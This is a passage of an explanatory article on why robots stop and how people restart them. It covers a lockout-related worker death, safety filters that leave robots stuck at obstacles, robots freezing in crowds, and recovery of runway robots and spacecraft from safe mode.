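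Security camera footage showed workers entering cells without locking them at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, in front of supervisors who did nothing about it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. Elsea had done so twice. When a machine in cell A900 malfunctioned, several employees, including the assembly manager, went in through the front gate without anyone hanging up a lock. Supervisor Michael Spikes followed less than a minute later, and Elsea entered about half a minute after him. She was standing about half a metre from her supervisor when the robot "restarted abruptly", according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2016).

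Ajin's managers knew about the missing locks. In October 2014, one of them warned the others by email that employees were skipping the procedure and that some managers condoned it. The safety manager sent another warning six weeks before the accident. One operator testified that changing a robot's welding tips took three to four minutes with the procedure and one to two minutes without it.

The Department of Labor's safety agency, OSHA, originally proposed penalties of just over $2.5 million. In 2020, Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout standard that caused a worker's death. The court imposed a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate and three years' probation under a safety plan with an outside auditor. Gatto later upheld most of the contested citations but dismissed several for lack of evidence, including one for an alleged failure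 to provide locks. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) puts the resulting penalties at $1.3 million.

### What a lock would have prevented

The procedure that Ajin's workers skipped is a form of lockout. Under the US standard, an employer must have the machine shut down before anyone services it, and the workers must put locks on the devices that isolate its energy sources. The EU regulation requires makers to fit machines with isolators, which must be lockable if reconnecting the energy could endanger someone. People must also be able to safely release any energy left in the circuits, because compressed air or a raised arm can still injure someone after the electricity is off.

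A machine that has stopped because of a fault may only be waiting for a signal, a danger that is easy to overlook. Lockout protects people against it. If a robot is waiting for a sensor to report that a part is in place, a worker who wipes the sensor to fix the fault can start the robot. Whatever started the robot in cell A900, Spikes conceded at the trial that a single lock on the open gate would have kept it still. Ajin admitted in its plea agreement that Elsea would not have died if the workers had followed the procedure.

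A reset button would have given her less protection, because it depends on the person outside checking the cell properly and knowing who is there. Lockout works even if nobody can see who is inside. Each worker carries the key to a lock that only that worker should remove, and the machine stays off while the lock is in place. Spikes told the court that when he walked up to the machine, he had assumed it was locked out. Everyone must add a personal lock because, when several people go in, each can believe that somebody else has made the machine safe.

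The accident is therefore strong evidence for keeping the energy off while people work inside a cell, but weaker evidence for latching every protective stop, because someone can still end a latched stop by pressing the reset button without looking. Where people only pass through an opening, the reason to latch the stop is the sensor's limits, so latching is justified wherever someone can stand undetected on the far side.

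### Robots without a fence

The dangerous area around a mobile robot in an open space is the floor it could reach before it stops. This area moves with the robot, so there is no fixed boundary for a person to cross. If the onboard sensors cover the whole area, they continue to detect a pedestrian who stays in it. A clear reading then means the pedestrian has left, and a manual reset adds nothing. In that case, the main argument for keeping the robot locked until a person resets it does not apply to the most common kind of stop.

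A robot's safety sensors can detect people only in the area they cover. Many safety scanners measure distances in a single horizontal plane a little above the floor, so they can detect a standing person's legs but miss an arm reaching across above the plane. After a collision, someone may be under the robot or caught against it, too close for the scanner to detect. A latch is justified here, as in a robot cell, because the robot could otherwise start moving while someone is where its sensors can't detect them.

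The argument also holds when the sensors or brakes may be faulty. A monitor cannot use a failed scanner to check that the way is clear, wherever the robot is. Masson defends the full stop near a prohibited zone for the same reason, as a response to a probable malfunction. The signal from an emergency stop button does not indicate why someone pressed it, whether the button is on a mobile robot or on a fence. A technician who reaches under a stranded robot to free a wheel needs the power off, just as Elsea did. The regulation requires mobile machinery to have an easily accessible device for disconnecting the battery.

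The check before the reset depends heavily on the fence. An operator who finds a cell empty and closes the gate can rely on it to stay empty, because anyone who enters afterwards will trip a safeguard. On an open floor, someone can step in front of the robot a second after the operator has looked. The operator can still find out why the robot stopped and whether anyone is lying under it, but once the robot moves off, only its own sensors can continuously monitor the path ahead.

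The EU regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or to do both if the risk assessment calls for it. The regulation's general section on stopping, which includes the rule that an emergency stop must latch, does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery. Driving has separate requirements on braking and stopping. The regulation does not cover aircraft, road vehicles (which have their own rules) or most household appliances, so it does not apply to a robot vacuum cleaner that halts at a virtual wall.

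Someone may still have to restart an autonomous machine from a distance, and the regulation has a new section on this. CEN, one of the European standards organisations, lists the "supervisory function" among the additions to the old directive's requirements. A supervisor receives information and alerts from the machine and can only order it to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The system must allow these orders only if the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, either directly or indirectly (presumably through cameras). The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

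These conditions would prevent an operator who cannot see Sterela's runway robot from restarting it. With a suitable camera, the operator could order the robot to move to a safe position. But the regulation also requires the control system to keep performing its safety functions while it carries out remote orders, so the full stop would still block the move. For the order to work, the engineers would have to change the monitor so that it lets the robot leave the zone.

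It is unclear how strictly the authorities will interpret these conditions. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation but has so far released only four provisional chapters. The explanatory notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished as of November 2026, according to IBF's *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Makers of mobile robots may have to decide for themselves what counts as an indirect view, and whether a supervisor needs to see the whole working area or only the part around the stopped machine.

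The regulation also requires makers to design machines that need as little operator intervention as possible, which is a reason to avoid latching. Where intervention is unavoidable, the operator must be able to do it easily and safely. A latched stop in a robot cell usually meets this requirement, because the reset button is a few steps from the person who tripped the light curtain. When the robot is far away, the operator has to travel to reset it, and the trip can be risky.

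## How a robot can freeze while every system is still running

A robot can halt permanently even though no latch holds it, nobody has pressed a button and no component has failed. Its motors have power and its software sends them a new command many times a second, but the command is always zero. This can happen when a monitor corrects the robot's movements instead of stopping it outright. It can also happen without a monitor, when the planning software rates every path it finds through a crowd as unsafe.

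### The smallest safe change

A safety filter is a monitor that checks each command from the main controller and, if necessary, replaces it with a safe one before it reaches the motors. Some filters leave the controller alone until the last possible moment and then switch to a back-up controller. Others step in earlier and change each command as little as possible. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the second kind with 83 people in a racing simulator, who felt more comfortable and more in control with it than with a conventional filter.

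Engineers often build these filters around a control barrier function, written *h*(*x*), which measures how far the robot's position *x* is from danger. It is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge of the danger and negative beyond it. If the command *u* is a velocity, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

choose *u* to minimise |*u* − *u*_des|², subject to ∇*h*(*x*)·*u* ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

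*u*_des is the command from the main controller, and α is a positive number the designer picks. The gradient ∇*h*(*x*) points in the direction in which *h* rises fastest, so ∇*h*(*x*)·*u* is the rate at which *h* changes under the command *u*. Far from the obstacle, *h* is large, so the robot may approach quickly. At the edge, *h* is zero, so the right-hand side is also zero and *h* may not fall any further, which means that a robot that starts in a safe position stays in one.

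The formula does not require the robot to make progress. The command *u* = 0 satisfies the condition in every safe position, and the filter outputs it whenever no other safe command is closer to the desired one.

### A round obstacle and a flat wall

Suppose a robot, small enough to treat as a point, has to reach a goal at (3, 0). A round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre stands at the origin. The main controller is simple: it always commands a velocity, in metres per second, equal to the remaining distance and direction to the goal. A suitable barrier function is *h*(*x*) = *x*₁² + *x*₂² − 1. With α = 1, a robot that drives straight at the obstacle gets these commands:

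| Position | *h* | ∇*h* | Desired command | Filtered command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 3 | (−4, 0) | (5, 0) | (0.75, 0) |
| (−1.5, 0) | 1.25 | (−3, 0) | (4.5, 0) | (0.42, 0) |
| (−1.1, 0) | 0.21 | (−2.2, 0) | (4.1, 0) | (0.10, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | (−2, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the last row the condition is −2*u*₁ ≥ 0, which rules out any forward movement. The permitted command closest to (4, 0) is (0, 0). Driving sideways at (0, 1) would be just as safe and would start the robot on its way round, but it is further from (4, 0) than standing still. At the next step the robot's position and goal have not changed, so the result is again (0, 0).

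A small sideways push is enough to free this robot. Suppose someone nudges it 10 centimetres along the edge of the obstacle, to about (−0.995, 0.1). The surface there is slightly tilted relative to the desired direction, so the filter removes only the part of the command that points into the obstacle. This leaves about (0.03, 0.30), which moves the robot further from the stuck point. Its speed along the edge is three times its sideways offset, so the offset grows faster and faster. An offset of 1 millimetre reaches about 80 centimetres in 2.3 seconds. At *x*₁ = ⅓ the way to the goal is clear, so the filter stops changing the command and the robot drives straight there. On a real machine, wheel slip or sensor noise would probably provide the push.

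If a flat wall along the line *x*₁ = −1 replaces the round obstacle, then *h*(*x*) = −1 − *x*₁. At (−1, 0), the filter again changes the command from (4, 0) to (0, 0). After a push to (−1, 0.1), the desired command is (4, −0.1). The filter removes the forward part and leaves (0, −0.1), which moves the robot back towards the stuck point. A harder push along the wall only makes it return faster. Even if the wall ends 5 metres away on either side, a robot anywhere along its face will move back towards the stuck point instead of going round.

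The difference lies in the curvature. Sliding along the round obstacle brings the robot closer to its goal, while any step along the wall takes it further away. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved a general condition of this kind. They studied a controller that combines goal-seeking and collision avoidance in one optimisation. It tries to reduce a function *V*, which measures how far the robot is from its goal. A stuck point attracts the robot if

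*H*_V − *cH*_h > 0

where *H*_V and *H*_h are the matrices of second derivatives of *V* and *h*, and *c* is the number for which ∇*V* = *c*∇*h* at that point. With *V* as half the squared distance to the goal, the left-hand side along the surface is −3 for the round obstacle and +1 for the wall. These are also the rates at which a small push grows in the first case and dies away in the second.

A round obstacle can trap a robot too, if the main controller weights some errors more than others. In the simulation by Reis and colleagues, the goal was at the origin and a round obstacle was directly above it. The controller weighted horizontal error six times as heavily as vertical error, so it steered robots toward the vertical line through the goal. Robots that came from above came to rest at the obstacle's top edge, including one that started well away from it, at (4, 4).

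### What designers can remove

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a filter of this type can create such stuck points only on the edge of the safe region, and that changing α or choosing a different valid *h* does not move or remove them. α has no effect because, as in the example, it is multiplied by zero at the edge. The paper also proved that for a robot moving in a plane around an obstacle of limited size, the number of stuck points is always odd. There is therefore at least one, where the routes that pass the obstacle on the left divide from those that pass it on the right.

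Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that the best a designer can hope for in this situation is a single stuck point that repels the robot. They tuned the main controller and the filter together, using simulated journeys scored on how close the robot came to its goal. In their obstacle-avoidance examples, this could remove the stuck points that attract the robot while keeping it safe. The method is limited to linear systems with linear controllers. Although the filter keeps the robot safe whatever the main controller does, only the tuned pair has been shown not to stick, so engineers would have to repeat the tuning whenever someone changed the controller.

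Reis and colleagues instead had the controller rotate its measure of distance, *V*, as the robot neared the obstacle, so that the pull towards the goal never pointed exactly into the surface. All their simulated robots then reached the goal. They proved that this removes the stuck points on the edge, but only for certain systems and shapes of obstacle. Hollow shapes are harder, and Mestres and colleagues give an example of an obstacle with an inward bend that has an attracting stuck point whichever main controller is used, even if that controller would otherwise reach the goal. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) presents a filter without stuck points, but notes that a robot may still circle a hollow obstacle forever.

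The problem also occurs on real robots. In *BubbleCBF*, Amani, Alyaseen and colleagues (2026) tested a wheeled Clearpath Jackal in a cluttered space that it had to map as it went. They made six two-minute runs with each of three set-ups. Without a filter, the robot collided in five runs. With a standard filter, it never collided but got stuck in three. With their new filter, it completed all six. Six runs per set-up is a small sample, but their simulations, with 100 runs at each speed, show the same pattern.

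| Target speed | No filter: collided | Standard filter: stuck | New filter: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| 2.5 m/s | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| 5 m/s | 62% | 19% | 0% |

Neither filter allowed a collision in any of these simulations. The standard filter got the robot stuck because it could slow the robot but not steer it. A Jackal cannot move sideways, and its commands consist of a forward speed and a rate of turn. The standard filter's condition contained only the speed, so if the main controller did not turn the robot away, the robot stood facing the obstacle. The new filter's condition also contains the rate of turn. However, its mathematical guarantee does not hold at very low speed, so Amani and colleagues added a separate manoeuvre for that case, in which the robot turns on the spot towards open space and then accelerates. Some of the improvement may come from this manoeuvre.

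Another approach is to accept that robots will get stuck and build in a way to free them. In *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), vehicles blocked one another with every barrier-function method tested, so the software checked for pairs that had kept similar headings for one second. For another second, it replaced their goal-seeking commands with commands to turn away from each other. These commands still went through the safety filter.

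### The freezing robot problem

In a crowd, the planning software can stop a robot before a filter has anything to correct. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every path ahead as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary detours, even though people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

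A robot can freeze because its planner has to predict where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, and the error in the prediction grows with time. If the estimate of someone's velocity could be off by half a metre per second, their predicted position could be off by 2 metres after four seconds. The planner has to avoid the whole area where the person might be. With enough pedestrians, these areas merge and cover the floor, leaving no safe path.

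Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty has little to do with the problem, so better prediction would do little to solve it. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) supposes that the robot knows every pedestrian's future path exactly. Each additional person still takes up part of a fixed floor area, so as the crowd grows, the planner's penalty for even the best remaining path rises without limit. Three people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to block a corridor, however accurately the robot predicts their steps.

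People get through crowds because they make room for one another. A planner that treats pedestrians' paths as fixed rejects routes that would open up as the robot approached. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats this argument and its conclusion, that the robot needs a model of how it and the people around it jointly avoid each other.

The remedy by Trautman and Krause is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd. The program first predicts a range of likely paths for each person and for the robot, as if each were alone. It then considers combinations of these paths and gives a low probability to any combination in which two paths come too close. In symbols,

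*p*(*f*_R, *f*₁, …, *f*_n | *z*) ∝ ψ(*f*_R, *f*₁, …, *f*_n) × *p*(*f*_R | *z*) × *p*(*f*₁ | *z*) × … × *p*(*f*_n | *z*)

where *f*_R is the robot's path, *f*₁ to *f*_n are the pedestrians' paths, *z* is what the sensors have observed so far, and ψ is the factor that penalises near-collisions. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, observes again and repeats the calculation. If a pedestrian shows no sign of giving way, the new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes round.

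The first test used video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the program planned a route between the start and end points of a pedestrian who had crossed a crowd. A planner without the cooperation factor took a longer path every time, by about 9% on average. The people in the video could not react to the robot, and it used gaps that they had opened for the pedestrian it replaced. The test therefore shows that the program can anticipate a gap, but not that people would open one for a robot.

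Trautman then tried the method on people who could react. A robot crossed 6 metres of a Caltech dining hall over 488 runs. Many of the runs took place at lunchtime, when there could be one person per square metre. A run counted as unsafe if a human monitor had to stop the robot to prevent a collision.

| Planner | Runs in the safety comparison | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed predictions of people's paths, no cooperation | 126 | 63% |
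| Cooperation, simpler predictions | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperation, detailed predictions | 108 | 19% |

Under the planner without cooperation, the robot often crept along the walls to keep clear of people, but it did not steer precisely enough for that. Cooperation mattered more than the quality of the individual predictions, as the theory implies. One reason for caution is that Trautman, who had developed the method, also judged when a collision was imminent. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all three planners usually failed.

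A fourth planner came closest to freezing in the literal sense. It drove in a straight line and adjusted only its speed, choosing the fastest one with an acceptable risk of collision and stopping if no speed qualified. When there were more than about 0.55 people per square metre, it made no headway until enough of them had left, so this stop is reversible. The length of the wait depends on the place, since a dining hall empties after lunch but a station concourse may stay crowded all day.

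Later systems have reduced freezing without eliminating it. In *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), a robot predicted the zones where it was likely to freeze or get in people's way and steered round them, which cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) warns that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report tests at higher densities than those used in development, so it is unclear how well their results hold in denser crowds.

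Learning from human preferences has not solved the problem either. The pavement robot in *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) generally behaves well around pedestrians, but in narrow passages it sometimes stops repeatedly until someone intervenes. It can also get stuck at a crossing if a pedestrian stays nearby, because it does not try alternatives such as edging forward for a better view.

Some of this caution is deliberate. Oh and colleagues note that early work on safety around people guarded against the worst thing a person might do, which can make a robot overly cautious. A robot moves more freely if its planner assumes people will cooperate, but it then depends on strangers to step aside.

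### Robots that block one another

Two robots that meet in a narrow aisle can each treat the other as an obstacle. Each robot's safety filter then removes the forward part of its command, and both robots stand still. If both try to pass on the same side, they may instead swerve back and forth together. On a larger scale, robotaxis can block one another in a street in the same way.

A shared plan would settle who goes first, but the robots may come from different makers or be unable to communicate. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) describes the blocked state as collective indecision about the order of passing. When each robot follows only its own local rules, this state can be stable, like the point in front of the flat wall. The paper proposes making each robot's decision depend on changes in its neighbours' speed, so that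 a slight difference between two robots grows until one goes first, without exchanging messages. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) instead derives conditions on the filter's settings under which a group cannot get stuck.

Guarantees against deadlock are not yet standard. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) reports tests on physical robots and in simulations with up to 30 robots, but states that the filter does not guarantee progress without deadlock.

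### Why this kind of stop is hard to notice

After a latched stop, the control system can show a warning light or send a message. A frozen robot may trigger neither, because there is no fault for the software to report. The sensors work, *h* is not negative, and the filter finds a valid answer at every step.

For the first few seconds, a frozen robot looks exactly like one that is waiting for someone to pass. Often only the length of the stop distinguishes them, so someone has to choose a time limit. Amani and colleagues counted a simulated robot as stuck if it was still stationary when a 60-second limit ran out, whereas the vehicles in *Reachability Barrier Networks* started their escape after one second. On a busy pavement, a robot with a one-second limit would start an escape every time someone walked past. A more specific sign is a lasting difference between the desired command and the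 filtered one, such as 4 metres per second against zero. This sign can identify a robot stopped by its filter, but not one whose planner has frozen, because then the desired command is also zero.

Average performance can also hide the problem. In the tests on the Jackal, the robot got stuck in half its runs with the standard filter, yet it covered slightly more ground on average with that filter than with the new one (8.75 square metres against 8.42).

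Bystanders cannot reliably tell when a robot has frozen, either. *Walking with Robots* (2026) analyses video of an airport robot that halted in front of two groups of pedestrians, who could not tell whether it was giving way or about to move and eventually walked round it on both sides. In the trials in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), some participants took a stop for hesitation and felt less comfortable. Trautman found that diners had trouble interpreting a motionless robot and might wonder whether it was switched off. The cooperative planner avoided this by turning the robot on the spot while it searched for a way through.

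Design-stage checks can also miss the problem. SMOF would find a path back to work for the robot at the flat wall, because the filter would let it drive sideways to the end of the wall. But the main controller never commands that move. An engineer has to analyse or simulate the controller and the filter together to find the stuck point.

A robot frozen this way may have nothing to reset. Restarting the software does not help if the position, the obstacle and the goal are still the same, because the filter will calculate the same zero. Someone has to change one of the three by moving the obstacle, giving the robot an intermediate goal beyond the end of the wall, or pushing it there by hand. If they push it only part of the way, it will drive back to where it was stuck.

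## What people must do to restart a stopped robot

The reset is usually the quickest part of a restart. In a factory, the worker who tripped the light curtain can check the cell, press the reset button and restart the robot within about a minute. Someone restarting a robot stranded outdoors has to make the same checks, but may first have to find it in the dark. Restarting a stopped spacecraft can take a team of engineers weeks.

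Most restarts involve the steps below, though the order varies and some robots need only a few of them.

| Step | What the person has to know | What the person needs authority to do | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the stop | That the robot is stuck and not just waiting | Interrupt the mission to check | The robot stands unattended until its battery is flat |
| Locate the robot | Its position and what is around it | See its position data | The search takes longer than the repair |
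| Find the cause | What the sensors read and the controller commanded just before the stop | Read the logs and keep the robot out of service meanwhile | The same fault stops the robot again, or causes the harm that the stop prevented |
| Make the surroundings safe | Who is near the robot, what traffic may come and what energy the robot still holds | Close off the area and lock the robot | Passing traffic or the robot itself injures the rescuer |
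| Remove the cause or move the robot | Where the robot may go and how to move it without its motors | Enter the area and handle the robot | The monitor stops the robot again at once |
| Reset | That the danger is over and everyone is clear | Clear the stop | The robot is ready to start with someone beside it |
| Restart in a limited mode | Which parts are suspect | Give up part of the mission for a time | A remaining fault appears at full speed |
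| Confirm normal operation | What readings a healthy robot gives | Declare the robot fit for work | A second fault goes unnoticed |

At a factory cell, one person can do all of this. Elsewhere, several people share the work, and the one who can reach the robot may lack both the data to find the cause and the authority to clear the stop. The steps can also conflict. For example, switching off the power makes a robot safer to approach but may erase the readings that would explain why it stopped. A robot that might stop far from its operator should therefore save those readings or transmit them immediately.

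### Fetching the runway robot

Sterela's engineers could not trust the robot to drive clear of the runway for an emergency landing, so the operator has to find it in the dark and fetch it. Masson therefore addressed the hazard "impossibility to free the runway" by requiring the operator to know where the robot is at all times.

The engineers require every position report to be correct, so the operator can lose track of the robot only if the reports stop arriving. Masson could therefore simplify the rule to forbid movement while communication is down. To enforce this with a full stop, the monitor must check how long ago the link failed and whether the robot is moving.

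The stop keeps the last report useful. Once the monitor has acted, the robot can be no further from its last reported position than

*v* × *t* + *b*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time between the last report and the stop command, and *b* is the braking distance. At 1.4 metres per second, the top speed for measuring lamps, a delay of five seconds adds 7 metres, and an operator with a torch can still find the robot. If it carried on working without a link, it could be hundreds of metres away by the time anyone set out.

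Masson's collision rule treats contact with a stationary robot as harmless, so the operator can walk up and touch it. A robot that has stopped facing the boundary of a prohibited zone would have to reverse or turn sharply to leave. Two other rules forbid these movements because the monitor covers only the area in front of the robot and at its sides, so the robot could not easily leave by itself even if the monitor released it. A person pulling the robot back can see what is behind it.

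The communication rule forbids movement only while the link is down, so it would no longer keep the robot still if the link came back while the operator was leaning over it. The operator needs a manual way to keep the robot stopped, such as a switch on the robot. Workers padlock the gate of a robot cell for the same reason.

### The operator as part of the safety case

A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Masson's solution moves part of Sterela's safety case from the robot to the operator. The engineers no longer have to show that the robot can drive clear of the runway, but they must show that its position reports and its link are reliable and that someone will reach it in time.

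Masson assumes that in an emergency landing the operator has time to fetch the robot. Walking the length of a 3-kilometre runway at 5 kilometres per hour takes 36 minutes, not counting the time needed to move the robot. An aircraft in trouble may not be able to wait that long. A vehicle would be faster, but an operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway while the robot is working, so the engineers calculated its stopping distances only for pedestrians. Before anyone drives out, the operator and the control tower have to agree that the robot is out of operation and will stay still.

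The operator also has work to do before anything goes wrong. In one of the deviations in Masson's hazard analysis, the robot drives to a different runway from the one on its mission, and that runway may be open for landing. The recommended protection is for the control tower to validate the mission and for the operator to check that the robot is on the expected runway.

A model checker cannot prove any of this. Timed drills at night, with the robot at the far end, would provide some evidence, as would a second operator on call. Replacing the automatic evacuation with rescue by a person still looks reasonable, because a person can drag away a robot with a flat battery or a jammed wheel, and either fault would have prevented the automatic evacuation. But the rescue's reliability depends on staffing, which an airport can change long after the engineers have finished their analysis.

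### Retrieval from places that people should avoid

In some places, sending a person to a stopped robot defeats the purpose of using one. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a safety system for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites, where radiation, contamination or unstable structures can endanger people. A small program, separate from the navigation software, stops the robot when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to verify that the program's decisions meet this requirement. They verified its connection to the rest of the robot separately, then tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory.

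The requirement covers the stop but not what happens next. If the obstacle is a waste drum, it will still be within 5 centimetres after the robot stops, so the reason for the stop remains, as it does for the runway robot near a prohibited zone. Benjumea and colleagues limit their framework to enforcing rules such as safe distances and emergency stops, and do not aim to verify the safety of the whole system. Whoever runs the site still has to plan how to recover a stranded robot, and in a nuclear store that plan can determine whether the robot reduces anyone's exposure to radiation. If the robot strands on one inspection in ten, and each retrieval keeps a person inside ten times as long as an inspection by hand, people spend as much time inside on average as they would without the robot.

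### Why a spacecraft waits for the ground

People cannot reach a stranded planetary probe, so its designers have to make sure that controllers can restart it by radio. The on-board fault protection, which acts as a safety monitor, puts the craft into safe mode when it detects a problem it cannot handle. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) defines safe mode as a state in which the craft switches off everything non-essential and holds an orientation in which it has enough power, keeps a stable temperature and can receive commands. Safe mode therefore preserves what controllers need for the restart, whereas the runway robot's full stop preserves little more than its position.

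The craft then waits, because its software has detected a problem but usually cannot identify the cause. Engineers on the ground can compare the data with the design, run tests and call in the manufacturer. Waiting usually does little harm, since a craft that is coasting or in a stable orbit stays on its path without doing anything.

Travis Imken of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and colleagues compiled records of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, launched in 1989. From these records, Pujari and colleagues calculated an average of 245 days between events and about 56 hours for a recovery. A spacecraft with these averages would spend about 1% of its time recovering. In their basic model, 71.5% of recoveries finish within 72 hours. In a second model, which fits the recovery times better, about 5% of recoveries form a separate group that takes around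 nine days.

The time between events follows a curve called a Weibull distribution. The probability that the next event comes within *t* days is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/θ)^β)

with θ = 227.9 days and β = 0.867. Because β is below 1, the risk is highest just after an event and then falls. The formula gives a 16% chance of another safe mode within 30 days, compared with 12% if events came at a steady rate with the same average. This may mean that some restarts leave a fault behind. It may also only reflect the mixing of troublesome craft with reliable ones in the data, since the troublesome ones account for most of the short intervals.

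These figures are approximate because some of the recorded recovery times rest on judgement and the analysis assumes that one safe mode does not cause another. But spacecraft sometimes enter safe mode twice in quick succession. In April 2025, the Jupiter probe Juno entered safe mode about an hour before its closest approach to the planet and again 45 minutes after it, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*.

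Much of a recovery can pass before anyone starts work on the fault. Pujari and colleagues count the outage from the event itself, so it includes the wait for the next scheduled contact, the investigation, the correction, any human delays and the time a command takes to travel. They simulated a proposed Mars orbiter that would contact Earth for four hours every three days. If it entered safe mode just after a contact, nobody would notice for almost three days, although restoring normal operations would take only 12 hours. In 99.7% of the simulated six-year missions, outages totaled no more than about 82 to 85 days. Outages would be shorter if contact were more frequent, or if the craft could diagnose more of its own faults and send better data about the rest.

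### Restarting in stages

Leaving safe mode is only one stage of a recovery, as the case of Perseverance, NASA's Mars rover, shows. The rover normally sends data to passing orbiters by UHF radio. While the radio works, it sends the main computer a regular signal, called a heartbeat. Each heartbeat resets a counter, project manager Steven Lee explained in Discover Magazine's *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious Issue* (2026). On 30 October 2026, the main radio missed 25 heartbeats in a row, over about 100 seconds. The computer switched to an identical backup radio and put the rover into safe mode.

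That time limit suits a relay radio on a rover that can wait. If the runway robot's monitor allowed 100 seconds without a signal, the robot could be 140 metres from its last reported position before the monitor triggered a stop.

The controllers brought Perseverance out of safe mode, went through the diagnostic data, and then found that the backup radio was transmitting at only about half its expected power. According to Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026), they stopped using both radios until they understood the causes and could judge at least one safe to use. In the meantime, the rover communicated directly with Earth over a much slower link, and the controllers kept its instruments and cameras off to leave that link free for diagnostic data. Nearly three weeks after the fault, the rover was awake and under control but doing no science.

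The switch to the backup had removed the original symptom, the missing heartbeats, but the radio was delivering less power than normal. The controllers found this other fault only by comparing its readings with normal ones. If they had assumed the problem was over when safe mode ended, they would have sent the rover back to work with a faulty radio. Seeing a ground robot drive off after a restart is a much weaker check than that comparison.

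Controllers also choose which functions come back first. The orbiter Mars Odyssey entered a safe standby mode on 28 November 2009. It resumed relaying data on 3 December, starting with a session for the Spirit rover, and its own science followed, according to JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Safe Standby* (2009). Relay work presumably came first because other missions depended on it. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter went into standby in February 2018 because of low battery voltage, and controllers ended safe mode eight days later. According to JPL's *Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter Mission Status Report* (2018), the team was still proceeding cautiously at that point, and full service was to follow over the coming days.

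Sometimes a stop changes a spacecraft's situation, and people must change the plan as well as fix the fault. On 21 November 2026, the European-Japanese probe BepiColombo was firing its thrusters to enter orbit around Mercury when it went into safe mode and cut the burn short, after about 77% of the planned change in velocity, according to LBC's *Eight-year mission to Mercury 'on track' despite spacecraft software glitch*. Controllers learned of this when the signal returned after a scheduled gap in contact, and within two days they had traced the problem to a software glitch. But fixing the software could not put the craft into the planned 58-hour orbit. It was in a 75-hour orbit instead, and the team had to adapt the remaining manoeuvres, as ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) reports.

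The team had practised this sort of work from June to October, when the controllers rehearsed each step of the arrival in simulations with faults that the trainers had added on purpose. In ESA's *Training while flying*, flight director Ignacio Tanco tells them to investigate anything they do not understand in a simulation as they would in reality. An operator who fetches a runway robot twice a year gets little practice from the job, so rehearsals may matter more for that operator than for workers at a factory cell, who press the reset button every day.

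### When contact fails as well

People can restart a stopped machine remotely only if it can still receive commands. In February 2026, a fault prevented one of the two satellites in ESA's Proba-3 mission from entering safe mode. The satellite gradually lost its orientation, its solar panels turned away from the Sun, its batteries drained quickly, and ESA lost contact. Dinner's *Will Proba-3 phone home?* reports that the operators considered steering the partner satellite closer to help them find out what had happened.

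About a month after the fault, a ground station in Spain picked up a signal from the satellite, which was by then in safe mode with its panel facing the Sun. Before any restart, the controllers ran health checks and gave the equipment time to warm up after a month of extreme cold (Wall, 2026, *'A great relief!' Europe's Proba-3 solar-eclipse satellite phones home*). The team had to deal with risks created by the long stop as well as the original fault.

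Fault protection can itself fail. In 2026, the American company Starfish Space lost contact with its Otter spacecraft because of a glitch in the fault-protection system, ending a $15 million NASA mission to inspect dead satellites (Boyle, 2026, *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*). People can walk to a robot that loses its link on an airfield, but nobody could reach Otter, so a mistake in its protective software could end the mission.

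### Whether anyone has to know the cause

The reading that triggered a stop can return to normal, and the robot can seem ready to go, before anyone knows why it stopped. Suppose the runway robot stops at the edge of a prohibited zone because the operator loaded the wrong map. The operator pulls it back, restarts it and sees nothing unusual, but the map is still wrong, so the robot plans the same route to the boundary.

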